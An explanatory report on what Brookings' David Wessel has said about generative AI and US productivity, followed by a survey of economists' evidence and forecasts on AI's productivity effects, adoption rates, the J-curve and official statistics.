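# David Wessel on whether generative AI will raise productivity growth

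## Who is David Wessel, and what has he said about AI and productivity?

David Wessel is an American economics journalist who directs the Hutchins Center on Fiscal and Monetary Policy at the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, economists have argued over whether generative AI (systems that produce text, code, images or other content on request) will raise US productivity growth, by how much, and how soon. Wessel's job puts him close to that debate, but his own remarks on it are hard to find. Other people wrote most of what Brookings has published on the subject, and their work is easy to mistake for his.

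Wessel spent three decades at The Wall Street Journal, ending as economics editor and author of the weekly column Capital, before moving to Brookings in December 2013. He has shared two Pulitzer Prizes and written books on the Federal Reserve under Ben Bernanke, the federal budget, and Opportunity Zones, a tax break for investment in poorer areas. He often appears on NPR's Morning Edition. His Brookings profile lists him as a member of the Data Users Advisory Committee of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which produces the official US productivity figures, but whether he is still a member is unconfirmed.

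### Productivity and pay

Labor productivity is economic output divided by hours worked. If a bakery's staff bake 2,000 loaves in 100 hours, their productivity is 20 loaves an hour. A better oven that lets them bake 2,200 loaves in the same time raises their productivity by 10%. For a whole economy, statisticians measure output as the value of everything produced, adjusted for inflation.

Small differences in the growth rate add up. *How will AI affect productivity?*, a May 2024 Brookings explainer, put recent US labor productivity growth at about 1.5% a year, compared with more than 3% in the early 2000s. Output per hour takes about 47 years to double at 1.5% annual growth, but only about 23 years at 3%.

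Productivity growth makes general wage growth possible but doesn't guarantee it. A firm that gets more out of each hour of work can pay more for that hour without raising its prices, and competition for workers should push it to do so. But pay has often lagged behind productivity. The explainer cites an estimate that US productivity grew 3.5 times as fast as the typical worker's pay between 1979 and 2021, with most of the gains going to corporate profits and to employees who already had higher pay and skills.

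Wessel discussed weak productivity growth on NPR in July 2017, well before generative AI was a public topic. The short transcript, WFAE's *Why Weak Productivity Growth Matters To The Economy*, is the best available guide to his initial views. The host, Steve Inskeep, opened by calling higher productivity the one sure way to drive up wages, "at least in theory".

Wessel told him that productivity growth had been weak for about a decade, before, during and after the Great Recession. The experts thought the economy could grow at about 2% a year, and President Trump and others wanted more. That would require productivity growth to return to the rates of the late 1990s or the years after World War II. Total output equals hours worked times output per hour, so its growth rate is roughly the growth of hours plus the growth of productivity. If a country can't count on many more workers and hours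 grow by only 0.5% a year, raising economic growth from 2% to 3% requires raising productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.5%.

Wessel called the slowdown a "conundrum" because new technology was everywhere. People had iPhones, yet the efficiency with which the economy produced goods and services was barely improving, unlike in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Inskeep joked that his phone was distracting him from work. Wessel replied that some people really did think so, but he didn't elaborate.

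He then offered two explanations from other economists. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University argued that the internet and the iPhone had less economic effect than electricity or motorized transport, which would mean the slowdown was real and likely to last. Dan Sichel and Lee Branstetter argued that the official data missed some of the innovation and investment then under way, which they expected to lead to more efficient health care, smarter robots and better online learning. Wessel said he was "kind of cheered" by this second argument. That is about as close as he came to taking a side, and it doesn't necessarily mean he was convinced.

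His remedies are a little odd, because they mostly don't address slow productivity growth. When Inskeep asked what government should do, Wessel cited Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who had recently said that "sometimes, growth is not enough". Bernanke wanted a broader set of policies for people and places hurt by rapid change, including better job training and help for people to move. Wessel agreed that government had a role in spreading the gains more widely. He also said that policy could help the economy grow, but he said almost nothing about how.

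Wessel mentioned artificial intelligence once, in a question about jobs. He said productivity growth often eliminates jobs in industries that adopt a technology aggressively, as the mechanization of farming did. Judging from history, he said, new jobs appear elsewhere because higher wages lead to more spending and demand. The big question was whether robots and AI would break that pattern and bring the end of work, "even though that has never happened before". He didn't answer it, though his wording suggests he leaned toward expecting the pattern to continue.

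### What Brookings published, and who wrote it

No article by Wessel on generative AI and productivity has turned up, nor has any podcast episode or radio interview in which he gives his view of it. He may well have said more than the easily found record contains, since he is often on the radio, posts frequently on the social network Bluesky, and has his own podcast, *Wessel's Economic Update*. But other people wrote several Brookings pieces that a reader might credit to him.

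In the earliest, *Machines of mind* (Brookings, May 2023), Martin Neil Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek argue that AI could speed up economic growth considerably.

The May 2024 explainer is harder to attribute because the stored copy has no byline. Whoever wrote it used "we" throughout, referred to other Brookings scholars as colleagues, and thanked David Byrne, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, with whom they said they had been studying AI and productivity. Byrne wrote a paper on generative AI and labor productivity with Baily and Aidan Kane of Brookings and Paul Soto of the Fed (Baily, Kane and colleagues, 2026). Baily and Kane are therefore the most likely to have written the explainer. This is an inference from the acknowledgment, but it fits the evidence well, and nothing in the text points to Wessel.

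The explainer is fairly optimistic. It concludes that AI will probably prove to be a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as electric motors did. Wessel may agree, but his running a center at Brookings is no evidence either way, since Brookings states on the page that its publications represent only their authors' views.

The newsletter of Wessel's own center, *Hutchins Roundup*, is a closer source. In its April 16, 2026 edition, Tristan Loa, Chase Parry, Jack Spira and Louise Sheiner (2026) summarized a survey by Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and co-authors, who asked economists, other experts and the public how AI would affect the economy. The economists gave a 61% probability to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Even in the rapid scenario, in which AI outperforms people at most cognitive tasks and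 robots do so at most physical ones, they projected real GDP growth of only 3.5% by 2050. These forecasts came from Karger's respondents, and Wessel did not write the summary.

The same goes for audio. Wessel sometimes hosts the Brookings Podcast on Economic Activity, and an episode list shows that he interviewed researchers about supply chains in December 2023, mid-sized banks in June 2024 and falling fertility in November 2025. But Sanjay Patnaik, who directs a different center, conducted the podcast's May 2026 interview about AI adoption in Europe and the United States, according to the transcript from Brookings (2026).

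### The exchange with Philip Jefferson

The one remaining occasion is a Brookings conference on inflation and the supply side of the economy, held on February 6, 2026, where Wessel moderated the closing keynote by Philip Jefferson, Vice Chair of the Federal Reserve. The transcript, Brookings' *Supply-Side Factors and Inflation* (2026), garbles the names of several speakers, so its wording may not be exact, but the sense of the exchange is clear.

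Jefferson had said in his speech that productivity in the business sector grew by 2.2% a year from the start of 2020 to the third quarter of 2025, compared with 1.5% over the previous business cycle. Part of the faster growth might be a one-time gain, he said, since many firms had turned to labor-saving technology when workers were scarce early in the pandemic. Other causes might last longer. Americans had been starting new businesses at a high rate, disproportionately in high-tech industries, and new firms tend to use more efficient methods. AI might already be having some effect, although most economists expected the bulk of any gains to come later.

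The usual hope is that AI will hold prices down by raising the economy's capacity, and Jefferson thought strong productivity growth could help bring inflation back to the Fed's 2% target. But he also said that spending on AI, above all on data centers, was already happening, while the most transformative changes might still be years off. If demand rises before supply does, inflation can go up for a time unless the Fed acts to offset it.

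Wessel's first questions were about statistics. A lapse in government funding had delayed that morning's jobs report, and he asked how much this hurt the Fed and whether private data could replace official data. Jefferson said the two were complements. Wessel then asked more bluntly whether it would be good or bad if the BLS went away. "That would be a very bad thing," Jefferson said, because no private body could match the government's coverage. Wessel expressed no opinion, but his persistence suggests that he wanted that answer on the record.

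On AI, Wessel began by describing "one view", that it will raise productivity growth, expand what the economy can supply and let policymakers "run the economy hotter". He didn't say he held this view. He said Jefferson made "a really good point" in replying that things could go differently, because people might expect the productivity gains and start spending ahead of them. Wessel suggested that the stock market might be one route, through the wealth effect, which is the tendency of people to spend more when their investments rise in value. He then asked Jefferson to explain why higher productivity growth would lead the Fed to set higher interest rates rather than lower ones, which sounds backward at first.

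The answer depends on the neutral rate, the interest rate at which monetary policy neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. Nobody can observe it directly, and Jefferson stressed that it is a theoretical concept. He used wages to explain why faster productivity growth raises it. In an economy in long-run balance with 2% inflation, wages can grow at 2% plus the growth rate of productivity without adding to inflation. If productivity growth rises from 1.5% to 2.2% a year, that sustainable wage growth rises from 3.5% to 4.2%. The extra 0.7 points are a real gain in pay, so households spend more, and the interest rate that keeps demand in balance is higher. In his speech, Jefferson had also said that the neutral rate rises because people who expect their incomes to rise save less today, and because firms want to invest more when capital is more productive.

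Textbook growth theory summarizes the household side of this as r = ρ + σg, where r is the neutral interest rate after inflation, ρ is how impatient people are to consume, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and σ measures how much people dislike having their consumption vary over time. If σ is 1, a lasting rise of 0.7 percentage points in growth raises the neutral rate by the same amount. Jefferson didn't estimate the increase in his speech; he claimed only that the neutral rate would probably rise "at least temporarily". He believed the Fed's rate cuts had brought its policy rate close to neutral. The practical worry is that if AI raises the neutral rate and the Fed leaves its policy rate unchanged, policy will loosen unintentionally.

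This is limited evidence of what Wessel thinks, partly because calling something a good point is part of a moderator's job. He evidently took seriously the possibility that an AI boom could raise demand before it raises supply, and he thought the audience should hear about it. But he did not forecast productivity growth, give a date, or estimate how much AI would contribute.

AI came up once more when a Bloomberg reporter in the audience asked how much of the productivity increase Jefferson attributed to the AI boom. Wessel, who was collecting several questions at once, rephrased this one as whether something "besides AI" was driving productivity growth. The reporter's question allowed for AI having contributed nothing, while Wessel's seemed to assume it had contributed something. Jefferson noticed the difference, remarked that this was one way of asking the question, and returned to the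 original. He answered "I don't know", said reasonable people could disagree because it was uncertain how far adoption had gone, and pointed again to new businesses. Later in the year, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Fed staff paper, that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appeared small so far and that the recent pickup probably had older causes.

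A hurried paraphrase of someone else's question is weak evidence of what Wessel believes. There is too little on record to show whether his view of AI and productivity has changed since 2017.

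## How could generative AI raise productivity growth, and why might it take years?

Economists, including some of Wessel's colleagues at Brookings, describe three ways AI could raise productivity: workers can finish their existing tasks faster, firms can reorganize and create new products around the technology, and AI can speed up research. This section relies on them because Wessel's public remarks don't explain how AI would raise productivity or how long that would take.

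### Three routes to more output per hour

Generative AI could raise productivity by speeding up existing tasks. A call-center agent whose software drafts replies can answer more customers in an hour, so the company can serve more people or pay for fewer hours. The May 2024 Brookings explainer cites case studies in which generative AI raised the productivity of call-center agents, software developers and mid-level professionals. The time savings seem to be concentrated in particular parts of a job. In the Gallup article *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports that frequent AI users say they spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort.

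Reorganizing work takes longer than speeding up single tasks, but it probably raises productivity more. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many kept the layout that a central steam engine had required. The big gains came after they rebuilt around a motor on each machine. The explainer gives a similar reason for the slow growth that puzzled Wessel in 2017: new technology kept arriving but didn't change how offices and factories operated. An AI tool that summarizes a doctor's notes saves a few minutes, but if the clinic's software also booked appointments, followed up on treatment and filed insurance claims, the clinic could divide work among its staff quite differently.

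New products could also raise productivity growth. Baily, Byrne and colleagues count ChatGPT as one in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, published in spring 2026. OpenAI's models existed before ChatGPT, but people had to reach them through computer programs or a website for developers. ChatGPT's conversational interface opened them to everyone else.

AI can also make research cheaper. Baily and his co-authors call a tool that does this an "invention in the method of invention". Generative AI can restore the flawed parts of a telescope image, find patterns in large bodies of text, draft grant applications, and run "digital twins", computer replicas that could let drug developers run some experiments in software. The explainer also cites Princeton physicists who used AI to control the plasma in a fusion reactor. Fed economist Carollo and colleagues think AI is already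 speeding up research, citing among other examples OpenAI's recent result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

The broader indicators are weaker evidence than these examples. Baily and his co-authors point out that US patents related to AI have run about 50% above their earlier level since 2019. But the rise began years before ChatGPT, and the patents are mostly for inventions in AI, so they don't measure how much AI helps people invent other things. Baily and his co-authors also find that about 60 public companies a quarter mention AI near words like "research" in their conference calls. That number jumped in 2023, but mentioning AI on a call doesn't show that a company is using it in research.

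### Light bulbs, dynamos and microscopes

Whether generative AI raises productivity *growth*, and for how long, depends on what kind of invention it is. Baily, Byrne, Kane and Soto distinguish these kinds most vividly in an earlier version of their paper, *Generative AI at the crossroads*, which compares three older inventions.

The light bulb made people more productive, so output per hour grew faster while it was spreading. Once everybody had one, output per hour stayed higher but went back to growing at its earlier rate. Economists call this a level effect. If output per hour after t years is A(1 + g)^t, the light bulb raises A but doesn't change the growth rate, g.

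The dynamo, which generates electricity, was a general-purpose technology, and each improvement set off another round of adoption and invention. In the formula, A rises repeatedly, and while this continues the result is hard to tell from a higher g. The microscope instead made discovery easier. If researchers find useful ideas at a permanently faster rate, g itself rises, which is a growth effect.

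Baily and his co-authors find suggestive evidence that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. They test for continued improvement more strictly than usual, by looking at costs. A higher benchmark score is weak evidence if the developer achieved it by spending more on computing, since labor productivity rises only when people can do more for the same input cost. Through 2024, the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months. A $349 graphics chip performed 0.3 trillion operations a second in 2007, and a $299 one performed 15.1 trillion in 2024, so the price of a given amount of computing fell by about 21% a year.

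They are less sure that generative AI will make a good microscope. Some researchers think these models rely on a "bag of heuristics" and have no underlying model of the world. If so, generative AI might never find a new scientific law. The Navier–Stokes result weakens that doubt in mathematics, but inferring a law from messy data is a different task from proving a theorem.

They also caution that earlier waves of information technology, including machine learning, are already part of the recent growth trend, and that their contribution may be fading. Generative AI might therefore have to add quite a lot just to keep productivity growth where it is. Growth could stay at 1.5% even if it would have been lower without generative AI.

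### A hypothetical example

Suppose AI affects 20% of all working time and saves 15% of that time. The saving is 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, so the economy can produce the same output with 3% fewer hours. Output per hour rises by about 3.1%, because 1 ÷ 0.97 is about 1.031.

If firms take ten years to achieve the full 3.1% gain in output per hour, AI adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. If they take five, it adds about 0.6. With a trend of 1.5%, growth would be 1.8% for ten years or 2.1% for five. In both cases, growth would then return to 1.5%, unless the technology or the way people use it keeps improving, but output per hour would stay 3.1% higher.

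Small changes to the assumptions can change the result a lot. If AI touched 40% of working time and saved 30% of it, output per hour would rise by 13.6%, more than four times as much, and annual growth over ten years would be about 1.3 points higher. Real forecasts are also sensitive to their assumptions. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two papers from 2024, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both used the same formula for total factor productivity (output relative to labor and capital combined) but reached very different results because their inputs differed.

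### How much people use AI

Headline adoption figures are high, but they mostly count people who have used AI at all. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp) reports on a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 US employees. Half said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, 28% said a few times a week or more, and 13% said daily. Regular use may not have changed much since. In October, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that 28% of employees used AI at least weekly, citing a two-year study that Gallup helped run.

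The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming track generative AI specifically, measuring hours of use as well as the number of users. Nordqvist (2026) reports their May 2026 figures in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*. That month, 45.2% of employed adults used it for work, up from 40.7% the previous November, but it accounted for only 6.3% of work hours. Workers reported time savings equal to 2.2% of all hours, or roughly 20 minutes for each hour of use.

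That total rose from 1.62% of hours in early 2025 to 2.16% a year later, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a data series from the St. Louis Fed. If workers had turned all the newly saved time into output, productivity growth that year would have been about half a percentage point higher. They probably didn't, since some of the time may have gone to longer breaks or lower-value work. The figures also rely on people's guesses about how long a task would have taken without AI.

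Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. Baily and his co-authors cite a Census Bureau survey in which about 17% of US firms used AI in March 2026 and a McKinsey survey in which 88% did in November 2025. The Census Bureau samples firms of all sizes, most of them small, while large corporations dominate McKinsey's sample. The results probably differ because large companies use AI far more than small ones.

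Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow". In their survey, more than 20% of workers use generative AI in four out of five occupations, but the share exceeds 70% in only one out of six. It doesn't exceed 70% for any single task. So even among people doing almost identical work, some use it and others don't. One reason may be the initial effort of learning to use it. That would explain why workers who perform one task that suits AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks. If learning is the obstacle, use within each occupation should grow as people gain experience.

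### Why firms take time, and the J-curve

An individual can learn to use a chatbot in an afternoon, but a firm may need to clean up its data, retrain staff, change who approves what, satisfy regulators and combine departments that have never worked together. Baily and his co-authors expect firms that were digital from the start to move first because they have less to change. Other firms could take a long time to reorganize. Engineers had the transistor and the basic principles of computer design by the end of the 1940s, but the productivity surge that economists credit to information technology arrived about fifty years later.

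*The Productivity J-Curve*, by Brynjolfsson and his colleagues, describes how this affects measured productivity. Suppose a firm has 100 people who make 100 units of a product a year, and five of them spend a year redesigning the work around AI. The firm now makes 95 units with the same hours, so its measured productivity falls by 5%. It has also produced a better way of working, but the usual statistics don't count most assets of this kind as output. If all 100 people return to production the next year and make 108 units, measured productivity jumps by nearly 14%, although the lasting improvement over the starting point is 8%. On a graph, the dip and the later rise look like a J. Productivity statistics understate progress at first and overstate it later, when the benefits show up but the earlier investment remains uncounted.

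The J-curve is a reason for patience only if firms are making the hidden investment. A firm that buys computing power without reorganizing its work gets the early dip in productivity but not the later rise. Fortune (2026) reported in July that, according to Goldman Sachs's analysis, spending on reorganizing work was growing more slowly than in the computer boom of the 1990s and lagging further behind spending on hardware. Official data may miss some of this spending. An Atlanta Fed survey implies about $280 billion of AI-related spending on intangible assets in 2026, but Goldman thought the gap remained even after allowing for that.

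### More code, not nearly as much more software

Faster tasks don't necessarily lead to much more final output, even where workers have adopted AI enthusiastically. The best evidence is from software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, when far fewer people had such tools. Adoption wasn't random, so keen or busy developers could still distort the results, but the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and the researchers ran the same test on non-AI tools as a check.

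Autocomplete tools, which suggest code as the developer types, raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by about 40%. Agents that write code alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%.

Those figures don't cover quite the same tools. Eastwood explains in the MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for the agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software directly. The fairer comparison is between a 140% rise in commits and a 30% rise in releases, which is still a very large gap.

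Demirer and his co-authors blame human bottlenecks. Somebody has to review the code, merge it, test it and decide that it is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, where a value near zero means that one can hardly replace the other. To see what that implies, take a simple case in which code (C) and human review (R) carry equal weight:

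Y = (0.5C⁻³ + 0.5R⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here Y is finished software, the exponents follow from the elasticity of 0.25, and C and R both start at 1. Doubling the code raises Y by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because review hasn't changed. The equal weights are only for illustration. The researchers' own model has several stages, but it also reaches a point where the only way to produce more is to improve the human part.

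The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps have become more common since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. The extra apps may not be very good, or people may need time to find them, and the data don't show which. The data also leave out software that companies write for internal use, where AI could be saving a lot of money, and a count of releases doesn't capture any increase in how much each one contains. The gain in useful software may therefore be more than 30%, or less if quality has fallen.

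Demirer suggests that firms use smaller teams and put more people at the end of the process, where the work piles up. Such reorganization will take them longer than installing a coding tool.

### Brynjolfsson's harvest and Frey's verification tax

In the 2023 Brookings article *Machines of mind*, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek gave two reasons for optimism. They expected language models to make workers more productive and also to increase the rate of innovation, which would accelerate growth. The article appeared six months after ChatGPT, so it was a forecast.

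By February 2026, Brynjolfsson thought the gains had begun to arrive. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports his estimate that US productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade. Brynjolfsson concluded that the economy was leaving the investment phase of the J-curve and entering a "harvest phase", though he said it would take several more periods of growth to confirm a trend. Many firms were still using AI minimally, but he had found a small group of "power users" who were automating whole workflows. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, was unconvinced, writing that there might or might not be a J-curve for AI. Carollo and colleagues attribute the recent pickup in US productivity growth mostly to older causes.

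The economist Carl Benedikt Frey expects much less. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, argues that computers sped up calculation and access to information, and that people could generally trust the results. But generative AI produces the writing or code itself, and its mistakes can look right, so someone with expertise has to check it. Frey calls this the "verification tax". If a memo that took an hour to write now takes five minutes to generate and forty to check, AI saves fifteen minutes.

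Frey's evidence fits this fairly well. In a large study of customer support that Brynjolfsson co-wrote, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14%, and Frey thinks it worked because the tasks were standard and the answers easy to judge. In a randomized trial, experienced programmers working on their own projects were about 19% slower with AI. But that trial is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026, because it used tools from early 2025 that are now badly out of date. Demirer and his co-authors cite other studies of coding agents that found gains of 35% to 40%.

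Brynjolfsson's J-curve suggests a reply to Frey. Audit trails, testing systems and rules about who is responsible for an error are the sort of hidden investment that lowers measured productivity now and raises it later. Frey says that such "verification infrastructure" would let AI deliver broad gains. On this reading, he has mistaken a temporary dip in productivity for a lasting problem.

Frey's argument implies that a firm pays to reorganize once but must pay someone to check every document, and more AI output means more checking. Mistakes also do more damage when an AI agent can move money or delete a database. And firms that hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts because AI writes the first drafts will eventually have fewer people able to check those drafts.

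The disagreement is largely about whether checking AI's work will become much easier. I/O-heavy office work may differ from programming, where automatic tests can catch many errors. In the software study, human review holds back releases, as Frey would predict. But the gain in releases grew from 10% with autocomplete to about 30% once agents arrived, as an optimist would expect from a technology that keeps improving. Frey seems right about the present, but less convincing when he treats the bottleneck as a reason to expect disappointment in the long run.

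Korinek, the third author of the 2023 article, now works with scenarios. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, includes a modest case in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030 and an extreme one in which growth reaches 15% a year. The range is so wide that the scenarios are more useful for organizing the uncertainty than for forecasting growth.

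### What economists expect

Karger and his co-authors tried to find out what experts as a group believe. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 unusually accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

The economists gave a 47% probability to moderate AI progress by 2030, in which AI can complete coding tasks that would take a person five days and run research laboratories with some supervision. They gave 14% to rapid progress, in which AI can also run a business as well as a competent chief executive, which leaves 39% for slower progress.

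Their growth forecasts were much more modest. The working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the median respondent in every group expected GDP to grow by 2.5% a year. That is noticeably higher than typical baseline forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run, but not transformative. The economists were very unsure of their 3.5% forecast for 2050 under rapid AI progress, with 80% ranges that ran from 1% to 7%.

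The 3.5% figure also understates the change in productivity. In that scenario, the economists expected the share of adults in the labor force to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050. If hours fell in proportion, productivity would have to grow about half a percentage point a year faster to produce the same GDP growth.

Many of the respondents' reasons for forecasting moderate growth are those already described: electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and some industries will still depend on human labor. Other reasons were physical, since power plants, chips and data centers take years to build. Some economists expected an aging population, lower immigration, trade wars or political instability to offset part of the gain. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. The respondents who forecast the fastest growth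 tended to count on scientific breakthroughs.

Most of the disagreement among the experts came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, so better AI alone may not settle it. The survey closed before the Navier–Stokes result and much else that happened in 2026, and the same economists might now assign rapid progress a probability above 14%.

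## Can official statistics show whether AI is raising productivity?

Official statistics show that US labor productivity has grown faster since about 2022, but they can't yet show how much AI has contributed. Output per hour can rise for several reasons, some of which don't involve working more efficiently. Economists therefore split productivity growth into parts before they look for AI's effect.

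### What makes output per hour grow

Workers produce more per hour if they have more equipment, if they are more skilled or experienced, or if the economy gets more out of the same labor and capital. In words, growth in output per hour equals capital's share of income times the growth of capital per hour, plus labor's share of income times the growth of workforce skills, plus the growth of total factor productivity (TFP). In symbols:

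g(Y/H) = α·g(K/H) + (1 − α)·g(Q) + g(A)

Here g(·) means a growth rate, Y is output, H is hours worked, K is capital, Q is the skill mix of the workforce and A is TFP. Capital's share of income, α, is about 0.4 in recent US data. The first term, α·g(K/H), is capital deepening.

The BLS calls the skill mix "labor composition" and estimates it from workers' age, education, sex and relative wages. An hour from an experienced engineer counts for more than an hour from a trainee. If AI led firms to hire fewer trainees, average skill and labor productivity would both rise, even if no engineer worked any faster. Statisticians calculate TFP growth as what remains after subtracting the other two terms from labor productivity growth, so it includes any errors in the other numbers.

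The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives these average annual growth rates, in percent, for private businesses outside farming. It has since revised the figures for 2024.

| Period | Output per hour | Capital per hour | Labor composition | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2000–07 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 2007–19 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2019–24 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

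For 2019–24, capital deepening contributed about 0.9 points (0.4 × 2.2) to labor productivity growth, labor composition 0.3 points (0.6 × 0.5), and TFP 0.9 points, for a total of 2.1%. TFP accounts for about half of the improvement on 2007–19, and capital deepening for most of the rest.

Heavy investment can raise labor productivity even if nobody finds a better way of working. If a data center boom makes capital per hour grow one percentage point faster, labor productivity grows 0.4 points faster even if total factor productivity (TFP) growth doesn't change. A company that fills a building with chips and rents them out adds a lot of output but very few hours of work.

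Slow growth in hours can have the same effect. Suppose output grows by 2.5% a year and hours by 1%, so productivity grows by 1.5%. If hours stop growing and output keeps its pace, productivity growth rises to 2.5%. Of that extra percentage point, 0.4 is capital deepening, because each hour now comes with more capital than it otherwise would, and the other 0.6 is counted as TFP growth. AI could be the reason firms need fewer hours, but they might also be working their staff harder or letting go of people they didn't need. The San Francisco Fed therefore publishes a version of TFP adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment.

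### The latest figures

US productivity outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), which reported the BLS release of November 5. No revision had turned up by early December. The 3.6% annual rate equals a rise of about 0.9% within the quarter. In manufacturing, the annual rate was only 0.3%.

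Productivity growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter, so the change over a whole year is a better guide. That change was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. For the second quarter, the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a year-over-year increase of 2.2%, even though productivity grew at a weak annual rate of 1.4% in that quarter alone.

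The economist Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), puts average productivity growth since mid-2022 at about 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s and nearly 3% from 1995 to 2004. If the extra 0.7 points lasted a decade, GDP per person would be 7% higher. But growth over the past year has been no higher than the average since mid-2022, even though AI use has risen a lot.

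TFP growth is less encouraging. It was 1.6% in 2023, 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025 (preliminary), according to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series, which republishes BLS data. Syverson says TFP growth has picked up too, and the 2023 and 2024 figures support that. But the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* reports that TFP grew only 0.07% over the four quarters to early 2026, after adjusting for how hard firms were using their workers and machines. On that measure, efficiency has barely risen recently, so there is almost no gain to attribute to AI.

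### Has productivity growth shifted?

In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster model the economy as alternating between long periods of high and low average productivity growth, with plenty of noise from quarter to quarter. They use past data to calculate the probability that the economy is in a high-growth period. At the end of 2025, this probability was 57% using labor productivity and 21% using adjusted total factor productivity.

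A simplified example shows why such a model reacts slowly. Suppose growth averages 3% in a good period and 1.5% in a bad one, and quarterly figures scatter around the average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. A quarter with 3.6% growth is only about 1.25 times as likely in the good period as in the bad one. Someone who put the chance of being in a good period at 50% before seeing that figure should raise it to about 56%.

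Abdelrahman and Foerster are cautiously optimistic anyway, because the 1990s boom began in a similar way. Labor productivity began to outpace TFP around mid-1996. When they ran the model on data ending in 1997, both probabilities were rising and labor productivity gave the more hopeful signal, but neither measure was conclusive.

In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Philip Luck rejects the comparison with the late 1990s. Output growth rose then from its usual 3% a year to about 5%. This time output has grown at about its earlier pace, while growth in labor input through 2025 was 1.3 percentage points a year slower than in 2013–19. Luck thinks firms kept too many workers during the pandemic and have been correcting that since, which would raise productivity temporarily. He finds that growth in hours worked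 later slowed most in the industries that had kept the most workers through 2021.

That is decent evidence for a temporary effect, but it is less clear that hoarding explains a pickup lasting more than three years. The San Francisco Fed's model contains no information about AI, so even a 95% probability of high growth wouldn't identify the cause. The model's data also stop at the end of 2025.

### Do the industries that use AI account for it?

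If AI caused the pickup, industries that use it heavily should have improved most. Nida Çakır Melek and Sydney Miller of the Kansas City Fed tested this by combining each industry's quarterly productivity data with a Census Bureau survey of how many firms use AI.

To see how widely industries shared the gains, they first ranked industries from the smallest contribution to the largest and added up the contributions. Between the third quarter of 2022 and the second quarter of 2025, the lowest-ranked industries, making up 64% of the economy, together added nothing on net. The biggest contributors were retail, information, professional and technical services, and real estate.

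They then found that industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher tended to have productivity growth about 2 percentage points a year faster. AI use accounted for 19% of the differences in productivity growth between industries. But it accounted for less than 3% of the differences in how much each industry's contribution to national growth had changed since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although a smaller share of manufacturers said they used AI.

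The second comparison matters more here, because industries that use AI heavily may have been growing fast anyway. Axios' *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason* describes a July 2026 analysis in which Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, compared industries before and after the pandemic. He found that industries with high AI adoption do have faster productivity growth, but that they already did before good language models were in wide use. He also found that TFP had changed little, and concluded that firms were getting more out of capital they already owned, with longer factory runs, fuller hotels and busier servers.

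Busier servers are an awkward example because greater use of AI is one reason a cluster of AI chips would run for more hours. Tedeschi's method could also miss AI's effect if AI kept these industries on their old trend when they would otherwise have slowed down. He himself told Axios that AI is probably part of the explanation.

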